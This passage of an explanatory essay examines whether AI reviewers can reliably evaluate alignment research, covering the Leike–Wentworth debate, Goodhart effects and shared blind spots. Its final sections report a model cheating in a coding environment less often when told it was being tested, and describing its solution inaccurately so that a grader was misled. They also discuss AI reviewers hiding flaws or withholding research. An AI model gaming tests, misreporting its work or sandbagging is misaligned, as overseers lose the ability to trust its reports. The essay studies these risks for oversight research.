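Supporters pointed to mathematics, physics and computer science, where recognizing a good idea is far easier than having it. One example from research on AI reviewers is a counterexample to a published theorem, which may take great ingenuity to find but which Castillo-Ramirez could confirm in a few minutes. Wrong percentages and citations that contradict their sources are also easy to confirm. One commenter added that if people can't recognize good alignment proposals, the field is in trouble anyway, because nobody could show that a human's proposal was worth adopting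 either.

Leike doubted that unaided people could reliably reject bad proposals. He was more optimistic that people with AI assistance would be better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. AI reviewers could provide that assistance without delivering a final verdict, if they can point a person to a flaw that the person then recognizes.

Leike also argued that accepting bad proposals is much worse than rejecting some good ones, because the AI can always write more. But when few proposals are sound, even a strict reviewer can approve mostly flawed ones. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are sound, and a reviewer approves only two of the sound ones but rejects 99% of the flawed ones. About 10 of the 990 flawed proposals still get through, so only two of the 12 approved proposals (17%) are sound.

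Writing 10,000 proposals would not help, because the numbers of sound and flawed approvals would both grow tenfold. The reviewer would have to reject 99.9% of the flawed proposals for two in three approvals to be sound. But if half of the original proposals were sound, the strict reviewer would approve 100 sound ones and five flawed ones, so 95% of its approvals would be right. Whether delegation works therefore depends on the quality of the AI's proposals as well as on the reviewer.

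### The case that flaws in conceptual work are hard to recognize

In reply to Leike's proposal, alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that evaluation is not easier than generation when Goodhart's law is the main problem. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize for it. If developers train an AI system to write proposals that reviewers like, they reward both good proposals and proposals that fool the reviewers.

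Critics in the discussion supported this with a counting argument. Only a tiny share of all possible ten-page documents that a reviewer would accept as good alignment proposals would work, because correctness is a strict extra requirement. A system that searches only for documents the reviewer would accept will therefore almost always find one that doesn't work.

A defender of Leike's plan objected that the same argument would apply to proposals written by people, some of which are good. The critics answered that human researchers can examine their own reasoning and don't have to rely on how the finished proposal looks. An AI's reasoning may be so different from a person's that writing a convincing explanation is easier for it than showing how it really reached its conclusion.

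The critics also doubted that alignment resembles mathematics. They argued that evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because these fields precisely define what they study, while alignment has no precise definition of an agent's goals or of human values. The defender replied that a good definition is easier to recognize than to invent.

Both sides used cryptography as an example. One commenter guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning to recognize a good design. Nobody has yet proved AES secure. The defender accepted that people make mistakes in judging encryption but thought it clearly easier to recognize a good system, or an attack on one, than to invent either.

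Conceptual arguments are also hard to judge because pointing out a flaw may not settle anything. The commenter who raised AES argued that people are easily persuaded by informal arguments with hidden flaws, and that the counterarguments can have hidden flaws too. When someone criticizes an argument about how future AI systems will behave, readers have another argument to evaluate, whereas a criticism of a proof can end in a counterexample that everyone accepts.

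Kim and colleagues' ratings suggest that experts disagree about whether criticisms of a paper are right, even in the natural sciences. When one specialist rejected a criticism as wrong or unclear, a second specialist in the same subfield usually did not. Experts will probably disagree more about criticisms of untestable arguments than about criticisms of published experiments.

### What would settle the dispute

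Leike's position is most convincing for proofs, where AI reviewers have found fatal errors that the authors then recognized and fixed. No comparable record exists for conceptual work, and the disagreements among experts there favor his critics. Experimental papers fall in between, because a reader can easily confirm that the percentage in the invented paper is wrong but may argue for a long time about what counts as deception.

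It also matters how strongly a paper has been optimized to pass review. Nearly all the detection rates come from papers that nobody designed to get past the reviewer, whereas Wentworth worries about systems trained to win approval. Researchers have fooled AI reviewers with papers written to mislead them. One commenter on Leike's proposal pointed out that the problem is much smaller if developers train a system to imitate existing alignment research instead of rewarding it for the reviewers' approval.

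The length of the evaluation may also matter. The defender of Leike's plan thought that fooling a reviewer is easier than doing good work when the evaluation is short, but expected the reverse when well-informed critics have plenty of time to look for flaws. AI reviewers could provide some of that scrutiny cheaply if they find the flaws that matter.

Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He expects people to evaluate experimental alignment research about as well as they evaluate other experimental sciences, and proposes automating it first. AI systems could then run many experiments on oversight methods, which might eventually make conceptual work easier to judge. He warns that mistakes may do more harm in alignment than elsewhere. Developers can try again if a flawed AI-written analysis ruins a training run, but they may not get another chance if the analysis leads them to conclude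 wrongly that a dangerous system is safe.

### Shared blind spots

When AI systems both write and review research, the reviewer may overlook the same errors as the author. Suppose a model writes a draft with 100 errors, then finds and corrects 80 of them when it checks its work. A reviewer that also finds 80% of errors, but misses them independently of the author, would catch 16 of the remaining 20. A reviewer that misses exactly the same errors as the author would catch none, although either reviewer would find 80% of the errors in an uncorrected draft.

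In FLAWS, GPT-5 missed some of its own errors at first and later found fewer than a third of them. Using an AI reviewer from another company should help, but models from different companies make the same criticisms as each other far more often than human reviewers do.

An AI reviewer may also notice an error but judge it too leniently. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites studies in which models favored their own judgments, and those of other models in the same family, even after controlling for differences in quality. The cause is uncertain. A model may favor familiar text, or it may apply the same standard of good style when it writes and when it reviews. Either way, a journal's AI reviewer would be easier on work by a similar model. Sharma and colleagues found no strong favoritism of this kind at machine-learning conferences, but most of the reviews they studied came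 from people with AI assistance.

### Ability and willingness to report errors

A detection rate shows that a model can find errors, but not that it will always report them. In most benchmarks, the model has clear instructions to look for problems and no apparent reason to hide any. In alignment research, a model with goals of its own might have a reason to hide a flaw in a method for detecting such goals.

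Carlsmith compares this with checking an employee's code. A manager's checks may catch innocent mistakes but miss bugs the employee has hidden on purpose, so the manager also needs evidence about the employee's intentions. Similarly, people who rely on an AI reviewer need evidence about its motives, from its behavior in many situations or from its internal workings. Carlsmith also warns that an AI system could deliberately withhold good research it was able to do, and a reviewer could just as easily withhold a criticism.

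Tests may misrepresent what a model is willing to do if it behaves better when it knows it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in a programming environment that tempted it to cheat, and it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence had little effect on the older Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

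In some other runs, Fable 5.2 described its solution using numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. peralice at first thought these runs were honest and that the automatic grader had wrongly marked them as cheating. An editor who read only an AI reviewer's summary of its checks could be misled in the same way.

peralice calls the results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work, and they concern programming rather than reviewing. They don't show that Fable 5.2 would hide an error in a paper. But if a single sentence can change a model's behavior this much, its detection rate on an obvious benchmark may not hold when it reviews real research. Planting errors in ordinary submissions, with nothing to indicate a test, would give a better measure of what it reports in practice.
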